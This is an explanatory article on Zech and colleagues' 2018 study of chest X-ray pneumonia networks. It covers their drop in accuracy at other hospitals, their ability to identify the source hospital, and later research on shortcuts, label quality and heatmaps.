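# Zech et al. 2018: how pneumonia detectors for chest X-rays learned to recognise hospitals

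## What did the study ask, and how was it carried out?

Doctors use chest X-rays to look for pneumonia, a lung infection that can appear as patchy white areas. By 2017, several research groups had trained neural networks to detect it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network that detects pneumonia accurately at one hospital also does so at another. They trained networks on X-rays from two US hospital systems and tested them on new X-rays from both systems and a third. Accuracy often fell at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, so the pneumonia detectors may have been using clues to the hospital as well as signs of disease in the lungs.

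The question mattered because Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, in *CheXNet* (2017), had described their network as better than practising radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Four radiologists at Stanford University read 420 X-rays, and the researchers scored each of the five readers, including the network, against the labels of the other four. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a reader's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases that the reader finds. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 420 images and the training images all came from one collection of 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), a research hospital in Maryland, so the comparison gave no evidence about how the network would perform at any other hospital.

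Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a radiology network on outside images. The nearest precedent they cited concerned photographs of the retina, where a network's agreement with human experts had ranged from 65.8% to 91.2% across outside datasets. They worried that clinicians who trusted a score from the developers' own hospital might overestimate a system and harm patients. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Ridley in an interview, *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, that the team suspected published results were too optimistic because "the bulk of noise in medical datasets is nonrandom". Random noise tends to average out over thousands of images, but the effects of how a hospital positions its patients or sets its machines do not, and a network can learn them.

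John Zech, then at California Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, and Marcus Badgeley of Verily Life Sciences shared first authorship. Manway Liu also worked at Verily. Anthony Costa, Joseph Titano and Oermann were at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, whose radiology department funded the study. The team posted a preprint in July 2018, and PLOS Medicine published the paper on 6 November in a special issue on machine learning and healthcare, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI may fall short when analyzing data across multiple health systems* (2018). The code and the NIH and Indiana images are public. The Mount Sinai images are private because of patient confidentiality, so nobody can repeat the whole study without that hospital's cooperation.

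### Terms and measures

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through many layers. Each layer slides small filters across the grid and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and filters in later layers to combinations of these. A final layer turns the results into a probability that the X-ray shows pneumonia. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct label for each image and reduces the error by adjusting millions of numbers, called parameters, which include the filters.

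Developers usually divide their images into three sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set, use the tuning set (often called the validation set) to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final measurement. A good test score shows that the network has done more than memorise its training images, but it shows that the network will work elsewhere only if the images there resemble the test set. An internal test uses new X-rays from the hospital or hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses X-rays from a hospital that supplied none.

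Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia, meaning the share of X-rays that show it, is a third at one hospital and a hundredth at another, and the two hospitals mark their images with different letters in the corner. In a collection that mixes both hospitals' images, the letters predict pneumonia. The hospital is then a confounder, because it is associated with both the image and the disease label but is not itself a sign of the disease. The letters are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) later defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real-world use.

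An external test can expose a misleading cue that is peculiar to one hospital, but it can miss one that all hospitals share. In a 2018 blog post about the preprint, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech gave the example of portable X-rays, which technicians everywhere take at the bedside when patients are too sick to get up. A network that raised its estimate for every portable X-ray might perform fairly well at a new hospital without detecting any sign of pneumonia in the lungs.

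The study's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. To compute it, pair every positive X-ray with every negative one and count:

AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

If two positives have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives, and the positive at 0.4 scores higher than all but the negative at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

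AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. If a network is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 X-rays it puts at 10% should be positive. A network can rank patients well at a new hospital and still be badly calibrated there.

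### The three sets of X-rays

The images came from NIH (1992 to 2015), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (2009 to 2016) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, whose collection has no recorded date range.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age (years) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays positive for pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

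These counts cover only frontal views. NIH had released only frontal images, but the Mount Sinai and Indiana data also included side views, and the labels distinguishing the two were unreliable. The team sorted several hundred of these images by hand, trained a separate network to tell the views apart, and used it to discard the side views. On held-out images, the network correctly classified 187 of 190 from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana.

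The most important fact about the data is that pneumonia was almost thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai X-rays as in the NIH ones. Part of the difference reflects who the patients were. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai X-rays with a record of how the technician took them, 31,838 were portable, and most of these came from inpatient wards. All the Indiana X-rays were of outpatients. NIH did not report its mix of inpatients and outpatients, but Zech and colleagues inferred from the low prevalence that it included many outpatients. Effusion, fluid around the lungs, was also more common at Mount Sinai (46.1% of X-rays, compared with 11.9% at NIH), but nodules were less common (1.3%, compared with 5.6%). The lower rate of nodules is hard to explain if Mount Sinai's labels were simply looser for every finding.

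A weak point in the design is that Indiana had only 39 X-rays positive for pneumonia. It was the only hospital whose data was never used to train a pneumonia network, so it provided the only external test of a network trained on both other hospitals.

### How each hospital's X-rays got their labels

All the labels came from the reports that radiologists had written at the time, and each hospital's labels came from a different procedure.

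At Indiana, human annotators read the reports. According to the literature review *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*, they first separated normal reports from abnormal ones and then coded the type of abnormality.

*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the software that labelled the NIH X-rays. It searched each report for disease names, then used handwritten grammatical rules to discard mentions that were negated ("no evidence of") or uncertain ("may represent", "concern for"). To check the labels, two annotators read 900 of the NIH reports. For pneumonia, 88.9% of the software's positive labels were correct, and it found 87.3% of the reports that the annotators had marked positive. An earlier version, tested on reports from Indiana, found 93% of the 40 pneumonia cases, but only 66% of its positive labels agreed with the human ones. A positive label therefore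 did not mean quite the same thing at NIH and Indiana, even though the two had a similar prevalence of pneumonia.

No labels existed for Mount Sinai, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a text classifier on 283 of them. The classifier was a logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of the single words and two-word phrases in a report. A penalty set most of the weights to zero. The team checked the classifier on the other 122 reports, then refitted it on all 405 and used it to label the unlabelled reports.

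The labelling was also more liberal at Mount Sinai than at the other two hospitals. An X-ray counted as positive if a radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, so a report that expressed concern for pneumonia would make an X-ray positive at Mount Sinai but negative at NIH. Zech and colleagues attributed Mount Sinai's high prevalence both to its patients and to differences in the threshold for calling an X-ray positive, but did not measure how much each contributed.

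### Training the networks

Zech and colleagues set out to reproduce CheXNet and then to train the same kind of network on another hospital's images. Like Rajpurkar and colleagues, they used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Their version had 6,963,081 parameters. The team took the starting values from a network already trained to classify everyday photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, rather than using random ones, and then adjusted them on X-rays. Such pretraining shortens training and tends to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of the training images that do not recur in new ones.

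Networks pretrained in this way usually take small images, so the team shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. An original chest X-ray measures about 2,000 by 3,000 pixels, so roughly one pixel remained for every 120. The team thought the loss of fine detail could push a network towards confounders, since a faint patch in the lung may vanish while a large letter in the corner stays visible. They did not test this by training at higher resolution.

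Each network predicted nine findings at once: pneumonia, enlarged heart, emphysema, effusion, hernia, nodule, collapsed lung tissue, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). Only pneumonia interested the authors, who included the other eight to improve training. For each finding, the training procedure minimised the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

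where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and p is the network's probability. For a positive X-ray, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Any cue that improves the probabilities lowers the loss, whether it lies in the lungs or at the edge of the image.

The reproduction was not exact. Rajpurkar and colleagues had used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and they had trained a network on pneumonia alone for their comparison with radiologists.

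For NIH and Mount Sinai, the team put 70% of patients in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set. They kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same set because a network could otherwise score well by recognising a person it had already seen. After each pass through the training images, they measured the loss on the tuning set. They cut the size of the adjustments to the network's weights tenfold whenever a pass brought no improvement, and stopped training after three such passes.

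Stopping early protects against ordinary overfitting, but not against learning hospital-specific patterns, because the tuning images come from the same hospitals as the training images and contain the same patterns. Zech et al. therefore treated failure at a new hospital as a different problem from overfitting, since every score they reported, in both internal and external tests, came from images the network had never seen.

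### Which tests came first

The team trained one pneumonia network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one, the pooled model, on both. They made five comparisons between a network's performance on new images from its training source (internal) and on images from elsewhere (external). The external images came from Mount Sinai and Indiana for the NIH network, from NIH and Indiana for the Mount Sinai network, and from Indiana for the pooled model. The team compared AUCs with DeLong's test, a standard method for judging whether two AUCs differ by more than chance would explain. To imitate screening, where missing a case is the more serious mistake, they also set the cut-off for a positive call separately on each test set so that the network detected 95% of the pneumonia cases, and reported how many X-rays without pneumonia it then flagged.

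The researchers reported that they had no prospective analysis plan, meaning a list of analyses fixed before they began. Their primary aim was to measure the loss of accuracy at other hospitals, which Oermann told Ridley they had expected. They planned the work on recognising hospitals only after they had trained the pneumonia networks and tested them across sites. Later, after outside reviewers had read the analysis, they added a comparison that ranks X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence and ignores the image. Measuring the drop in accuracy therefore tested an expectation they already held, but their explanation for it rests on analyses they chose after seeing the drop.

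## How far did performance fall at other hospitals, and why?

The NIH and Mount Sinai networks each scored lower at the other two hospitals than at its own. Zech and colleagues reported the following AUCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals give the range of values reasonably compatible with the test data.

| Network trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
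|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |

The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell by 0.085 at NIH (P < 0.001 for both). At Indiana, their AUCs fell by 0.025 and 0.046 respectively, but neither drop was statistically significant (P = 0.580 and P = 0.273). The pooled model's AUC fell significantly, from 0.931 on new NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays to 0.815 at Indiana. Internal performance was therefore significantly better in three of the five comparisons, which is the paper's main result.

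Losses of this size are common in radiology. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. By the same measure, the NIH network lost 7% at Mount Sinai and the Mount Sinai network lost 11% at NIH.

The two non-significant results are only weak evidence that the networks worked as well at Indiana as at home. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so a few unusual cases could change the AUC substantially, and the confidence intervals there are about 0.16 wide. The published intervals imply that a drop at Indiana had to reach roughly 0.08 or 0.09 to be significant. A loss of 0.055, which was easy to detect with Mount Sinai's thousands of positives, would not have been significant at Indiana. The abstract describes the performance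 at Indiana as "equivalent", but the data are compatible with anything from a modest improvement to a loss of more than 0.1. Zech and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the small number of cases may have hidden real drops.

### Comparing networks on the same X-rays

A network's AUC can fall at a new hospital because the network has learned the wrong things, or because the X-rays there are harder to classify. Comparing the network with one trained locally, on the same test images, is one way to control for difficulty. Zech and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published AUCs are enough to calculate it. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the NIH network's AUC was 0.107 lower than the local network's (0.695 against 0.802). On NIH's X-rays, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was only 0.033 lower than the local network's (0.717 against 0.750).

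The two methods rank the networks differently. The Mount Sinai network fell further below its own home score, but the NIH network trailed the locally trained network by more. The NIH network scored only 0.750 on NIH's X-rays, which is 0.052 below the Mount Sinai network's home score. Most of the Mount Sinai network's 0.085 drop at NIH corresponds to that gap. The remaining 0.033 may be partly due to chance, since the two networks' confidence intervals at NIH overlap and the paper doesn't directly test the difference.

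This comparison has its own weakness, because the local networks were not equally well trained. NIH supplied more X-rays than Mount Sinai but less than a tenth as many pneumonia cases. Training on so few cases could have made the NIH network worse at every hospital. It would then fall further behind the local network at Mount Sinai, and a network trained elsewhere could more easily match it at NIH.

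In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?* (2019), Pooch, Ballester and Barros found the same asymmetry in a larger test. They trained copies of CheXNet on four public collections: NIH's, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. For pneumonia on NIH's X-rays, the network trained on the Boston set scored 0.766 and the one trained on NIH's own set scored 0.757. On Stanford's X-rays, the NIH-trained network scored 0.597 and the Stanford-trained one 0.762. The NIH training set contained 978 X-rays positive for pneumonia, compared with 12,736 in the Boston set. Some of the apparent failure to generalise may therefore come from the NIH set having so few positive X-rays to train on.

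### Probabilities and cut-offs

Calibration worsened far more than ranking did. A calibration plot sets the observed frequency of disease against the predicted probability, and its slope is 1 if the two rise at the same rate. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for the Mount Sinai network at NIH, to 10.4, for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network was trained on X-rays with far more pneumonia, so its probabilities were much too high at NIH. The NIH network's probabilities were too low at Mount Sinai. Even a network that had learned only real signs of pneumonia would need recalibrating after a move between hospitals with such different rates of the disease, so these slopes are not evidence of a shortcut.

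Zech and colleagues reset each network's cut-off for a positive call on every test set so that it caught 95% of pneumonia cases. At these cut-offs, the Mount Sinai network correctly cleared 43.2% of the X-rays without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9.0% at Indiana. The NIH network cleared 24.7% at NIH, 21.2% at Mount Sinai and 18.2% at Indiana. A hospital could find such a cut-off only by first labelling a sample of its own X-rays. The study does not show what would happen if a hospital installed one of these networks with its original cut-off.

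Two later studies kept the cut-offs fixed. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH's X-rays, chose a cut-off for each finding there, and applied the same cut-offs at Stanford. The network detected 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays for edema with an AUC of 0.83, but the cut-off was in the wrong place for them.

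Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, mostly saw the opposite error. Their NIH-trained DenseNet-161, tested on PadChest with fixed cut-offs, correctly identified 99.9% of positives but only 0.5% of negatives, averaged over six findings. A hospital therefore can't assume that the errors of a network trained elsewhere will mostly be false alarms.

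### What could have caused the drops?

A network trained at a single hospital cannot have learned that pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. Every image in the NIH training set came from NIH, so a mark that identifies NIH appears on X-rays with and without pneumonia and does not help predict the label. Only the pooled model was trained on data from two hospitals with different pneumonia rates. The single-hospital models' drops in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai therefore need another explanation.

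A difference in prevalence does not lower AUC by itself. AUC measures how often a model scores a positive case above a negative one, so it would stay the same at a hospital that had the same kinds of cases but a different ratio of positives to negatives.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, offer a useful way to sort the remaining candidates. Write x for an X-ray and y for its label. The data at each hospital follow a joint distribution, which splits into two parts:

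p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of images, while concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the chance that a given image is labelled positive. Under concept shift, the same X-ray would get different labels at different hospitals.

Differences between hospitals' patients are one source of covariate shift. Patients at Mount Sinai were older than those at NIH, and far more of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, which can hide or resemble pneumonia. Differences in severity can also change a network's AUC, even if the network uses only the lung area of the image, because advanced pneumonia is easier to see than early pneumonia.

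Hospitals also use different scanners, exposure settings and image compression, so a network's filters may respond differently to the same lung in a brighter or grainier picture. Pooch and colleagues found that the distribution of pixel brightness differed among their four collections, except that Stanford's and Boston's were alike.

A network trained at a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different scanners and had different rates of pneumonia, so a network trained only at Mount Sinai could have gained accuracy by recognising the scanner. That cue would be useless or misleading at NIH. Zech and colleagues did not measure how much the Mount Sinai pneumonia network relied on it.

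Finally, Mount Sinai's labels counted possible pneumonia as positive, while NIH's often did not. Even a network that had learned the NIH rule perfectly could lose accuracy when scored against Mount Sinai's labels, so the difference in labelling is an alternative explanation for the drop in AUC.

### The case for blaming the labels

Cohen and colleagues argued that differences in labels matter more than differences in images. They trained DenseNets on four large public collections, totalling over 200,000 X-rays, and tested each network on the other collections. Enlarged heart, edema and effusion transferred best, and five other findings transferred reasonably well. But the network trained on NIH data did poorly on pneumonia elsewhere, and networks that did well on pneumonia at other hospitals did poorly at NIH. If unfamiliar images were the whole problem, they reasoned, performance should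 not hold up for more than half of the findings while varying so much for the rest.

They also found that two networks could agree closely about a set of X-rays yet both score badly against its labels. It is at least plausible, then, that the problem lies with the labels rather than the networks.

Cohen and colleagues report that NIH's original pneumonia labels agreed with newer labels for the same X-rays with an F1 score of only 10%, but this figure exaggerates how wrong the NIH labels are. The newer labels came from a Kaggle competition, for which a single radiologist marked each image for "lung opacity". Cohen and colleagues counted every opacity as pneumonia, although an opacity can equally be fluid, a tumour or collapsed lung. The opacity label covered 32% of the competition's images, whereas NIH's pneumonia label covers 1.2% of its whole collection. Two labels with such different frequencies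 cannot reach a high F1 score, even if every pneumonia case is also an opacity.

The argument from uneven transfer also has a gap. An enlarged heart is a big, simple shape, while pneumonia may be only a faint patch. A change of scanner could easily make pneumonia harder to detect without affecting the detection of enlarged hearts, even if the labels meant the same thing at each hospital.

However, other evidence suggests that pneumonia labels are unreliable. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 20 X-rays labelled as pneumonia from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with 45% and 40% of the Boston labels, and with 35% and 15% of the Stanford ones. The samples are tiny, and the radiologists sometimes disagreed with each other. But across all six findings in the study, the written report matched the radiologists' reading rather than the label in 64 of the 70 disputed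 Stanford cases, so many of the errors probably arose when software turned reports into labels.

What a hospital should do depends on why performance fell. Pooch and colleagues suggested training a network further on a small set of images from the machines it will be used with, which makes sense if the images are the problem. Cohen and colleagues advised against adapting networks to local data, because a network might only learn local labelling habits and score higher without getting better at finding disease. They proposed naming each output after its source, such as "NIH Pneumonia", so that users would not mistake it for a universal definition.

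### Later tests of NIH-trained networks

If labels are a large part of the problem, networks should score higher when careful human readers label the test X-rays. Three studies with comparable results trained networks on NIH data and tested them on Stanford data. The AUCs are averages over several findings, including pneumonia.

| Study | Findings | Source of Stanford labels | AUC at NIH | AUC at Stanford |
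|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooch and colleagues | 8 | Software reading reports | 0.834 | 0.682 |
| Rafferty and Rajan (DenseNet-161) | 6 | Software reading reports | 0.921 | 0.516 |
| Chapagai and colleagues (DenseNet-121) | 8 | Consensus of 3 or 5 radiologists | 0.857 | 0.824 |

The drop was small where radiologists had labelled the Stanford X-rays and large where software had labelled them. This fits the argument about labels, but the studies also differed in their findings, image sizes and selection of X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues also had only 720 X-rays from Stanford.

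Rafferty and Rajan's result is hard to explain by labels alone. All seven of their NIH-trained networks scored between 0.484 and 0.538 at Stanford, which is close to guessing, while Pooch and colleagues got 0.682 against labels from Stanford's software. Differences in X-ray angle can't explain the result either, because Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays taken from back to front. They concluded that the choice of training and test hospitals mattered more than the design of the network. Yet their Stanford-trained networks scored from 0.543 to 0.880 on PadChest, depending on the design, and they used only one random seed. Their results are better evidence that performance at a new hospital can be erratic than that NIH-trained networks are useless at Stanford.

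A network can also perform better at other hospitals than at the one that supplied its training data. Zech and colleagues had pointed out that this might happen if a network trained on noisy labels was tested on clear cases that a physician had picked and labelled. Chapagai and colleagues found a possible example in 3,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. Their DenseNet's average AUC across ten findings rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. Their vision transformer, a network with a different design, improved by a similar amount.

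Chapagai and colleagues considered this consistent with cleaner labels in Hanoi. But a panel of radiologists also labelled the Stanford X-rays, and the AUC fell slightly there. Another possible explanation is that the Hanoi X-rays were easier to read. All of them were taken from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand. At Stanford, 84% of the X-rays with a recorded view were taken from front to back, as portable X-rays usually are. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing Spanish and NIH X-rays, because the labels, the selection of cases and the images all differed along with the hospital. To separate the effects of labels and images, a panel of radiologists would have to relabel the NIH test set too. If the NIH score then rose to the Hanoi level, the labels would be the likelier cause.

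## How could a network tell which hospital an X-ray came from?

A pneumonia network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if something in the image identifies the hospital. To test whether anything does, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which of the three hospitals an X-ray came from. It had the same basic design as the pneumonia networks, but it was trained on hospital labels and produced a probability for each hospital. On new X-rays, it correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

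Indiana accounted for 34 of the 48 mistakes. It supplied fewer than 3,000 training images, while the other two hospitals supplied tens of thousands each, so the network had far fewer examples of what was typical of Indiana.

The network was almost certainly using traces of how each hospital made or handled its images, because differences between the hospitals' patients can't explain such high accuracy. Fluid around the lungs, for example, was more typical of Mount Sinai, but more than 13,000 NIH X-rays showed it too, and the network assigned only 12 NIH test images in total to the wrong hospital. Zech and colleagues also analysed internal features, the numbers that a network computes from an image shortly before its final output. The hospital accounted for more of the variation in these numbers than pneumonia did.

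### Which parts of the image identified the hospital

The team drew activation maps, a kind of heatmap, for 100 NIH test images. The method uses the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each region of the grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, and the layer records how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns is present there.

Normally, the network averages each pattern's strength over all 49 regions and uses the averages to calculate one score per hospital. For the map, the team left out the averaging and calculated scores for each region by itself:

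score = constant for the hospital + sum over all patterns of (pattern's weight for the hospital × pattern's strength in the region)

A function called softmax then turns a region's three scores into probabilities:

P(NIH) = e^(NIH score) ÷ [e^(NIH score) + e^(Mount Sinai score) + e^(Indiana score)]

If a region scored 5 for NIH and 1 for each of the other hospitals, P(NIH) would be 148.4 ÷ (148.4 + 2.7 + 2.7), or about 0.96.

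On average, this probability was at least 95% in 35.7 of the 49 regions, and the count for a single image ranged from 21 to all 49. Corners contributed especially strongly. When the team adjusted the maps to show only the most influential regions, the maps highlighted laterality markers, the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to show the patient's left or right side. These tokens often differed between hospitals, which made recognition easy. But the network did not depend on them, because it found evidence of the hospital in most of the image.

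The count of 35.7 may exaggerate how widely the evidence was spread. By the last layer, the values for a region also depend on pixels outside it, so a marker in one corner can affect the scores of nearby regions. Covering the markers and running the network again would have been a cleaner test, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

Zech and colleagues suspected that the rest of the evidence came from how hospitals acquire X-rays, process them with software, and compress the files for storage or transfer. Each of these steps can affect the whole image, which would explain why the network could recognise the hospital from so many regions. The team did not test the steps separately.

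Such causes are hard to separate even with newer methods. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached small classifiers at 17 depths of a network trained on X-rays and medical text. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had suggested that noise spread across an image affects the early layers, while a small object affects later ones. On X-rays from PadChest, the classifiers for collapsed lung became more confident in the early layers, which scanner noise might cause. But the images from one of the two scanner makers also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the noise or the marker was responsible.

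### Wards and scanners within Mount Sinai

Zech and colleagues trained another network to distinguish portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

The perfect score is less surprising given what the team found when they later looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so air appeared white instead of black. These images also had distinctive text showing the patient's side and the use of a portable scanner. A simple program that measured the brightness of the lungs could probably have sorted most of the X-rays. The researchers had already trained networks on the images before they noticed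 these differences.

Pneumonia was more common in the ward X-rays (41.1%) than in the emergency ones (32.8%), so a pneumonia network could gain something by recognising the department. The published counts imply that the gain would be tiny, although the paper does not make this calculation. With 28,841 ward X-rays and 2,235 emergency ones, the two rates imply that the wards supplied 94.2% of the positive X-rays and 91.9% of the negative ones. Suppose a model ignored everything except the department and scored every ward X-ray above every emergency one. It would rank a pair correctly if the positive came from a ward and the negative from the emergency department, and pairs from the same department would tie:

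AUC = (0.942 × 0.081) + ½ × [(0.942 × 0.919) + (0.058 × 0.081)] ≈ 0.51

This is barely better than guessing, because the two rates of pneumonia are fairly close and 93% of the X-rays came from the wards, so most pairs come from the same department and are tied. Even with equal numbers from both departments, the AUC would be only about 0.54. A cue that is easy to recognise can therefore be nearly useless for predicting disease. The difference between these two departments' scanners is also unlikely to explain much of the Mount Sinai network's drop in performance at NIH.

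Portable scanning in general could be a stronger cue, but we can't do the same calculation for it because the paper does not give the pneumonia rate among Mount Sinai's 7,736 non-portable X-rays.

### Markers and portable X-rays in disease networks

Some accounts of the study treat the network that identified hospitals and the network that detected pneumonia as one. Geirhos and colleagues described a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly, for example from a metal token. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) similarly describes hospital tokens as cues that earlier studies had found in abnormality detection.

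The near-perfect accuracy and the heatmaps of markers in Zech et al. come from the network trained to identify hospitals. Markers helped with that task, but this does not show that a network trained to detect pneumonia relied on them. The paper has no heatmaps from a pneumonia network, and it mentions reliance on portable scanners only as something such a network could learn.

Zech did publish heatmaps from disease networks in his blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* These networks had learned from NIH X-rays alone. For each of the 49 regions, Zech calculated

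ln(disease probability based on the region ÷ share of X-rays in the dataset with the disease)

A region that implies twice the usual risk gets a value of about +0.69, and one that implies half the usual risk gets −0.69.

In a dataset where only 1.2% of X-rays were positive, the network gave one X-ray a 5% probability of pneumonia, higher than it gave 97.5% of the dataset. The possible signs of pneumonia were mainly in the lower right lung, but two of the most suspicious areas there had negative values. The strongest positive values were along the lower edges of the image. Zech suggested that the framing might identify a scanner or a type of examination associated with pneumonia.

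In another example, the network predicted a 2.4% risk, at the 88th percentile. On the heatmap, a suspicious area in the upper right lung had a large negative value, while the word PORTABLE in one upper corner, the laterality markers in the other and parts of the image's edge all had positive values. The heatmaps for enlarged hearts highlighted the heart, along with some markers. Zech thought networks might depend more on outside cues for pneumonia because its signs are harder to detect.

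A few examples like these are weak evidence. Zech did not report how often the pattern occurred across the dataset, so readers can't tell how typical the chosen images were. NIH's data does not record which X-rays were portable, so he could not measure how strongly portable scanning was associated with pneumonia. Each region of the map is also much larger than a word or a marker, so a high value in a corner might come from something else nearby.

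A more direct test is to change the marker and see whether the prediction changes. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports an experiment in which researchers swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. Adding the marker that was more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds significantly less. The experiment shows that networks trained to detect disease can rely on markers, though it involved a different disease and datasets from those in Zech et al.

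### How much a heatmap can reveal

A normal-looking heatmap does not rule out a shortcut. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues cited Zech and colleagues among researchers who had linked unexpected heatmaps to confounding. To test the link, they built medical imaging tasks in which the hospital or the X-ray view predicted the disease, then changed that relationship in the test data. They trained some networks to ignore areas that experts had not marked as relevant. This improved performance on the changed data, but networks whose heatmaps matched the experts' regions more closely did not consistently perform better. If a hospital's traces run through the whole image, a network could use them while its heatmap highlights the lungs.

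Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could warn of individual errors at NIH, Stanford and the two Hanoi hospitals. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, relative to the share of the image that the chest occupied. For their DenseNet-121, heatmaps for wrong positive calls were about as concentrated on the chest as those for correct positive calls. They then added this measure to an error detector they had calibrated at NIH, which used the network's confidence. Adding it raised the AUC for detecting errors by less than 0.011 at every site, and lowered it by 0.023 for the DenseNet's positive calls in Hanoi.

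These maps are not an independent check on the disease score, because in a network like DenseNet-121 the values in an activation map add up to that score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map shows how the score is distributed over the image but gives no separate evidence about whether it is right. The maps may still help researchers find a suspicious pattern across many images, a use that Chapagai and colleagues did not test.

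### Recognising the source without the markers

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later removed the markers by cropping each X-ray to a square from its centre. In *When More is Less*, they trained networks to identify from this square whether the X-ray came from NIH, Stanford, Boston or PadChest. They used equal numbers of X-rays from each source, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Size of central square (pixels) | Accuracy among four sources |
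|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 99.4% |
| 64 × 64 | 97.4% |
| 32 × 32 | 90.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 79.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 73.0% |

With the 8 by 8 squares, a network could also separate Stanford and Boston from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy. Each square has only 64 pixels and is far from the corners where technicians put markers. This is stronger evidence than the 7 by 7 maps because the network could not use any pixels outside the square.

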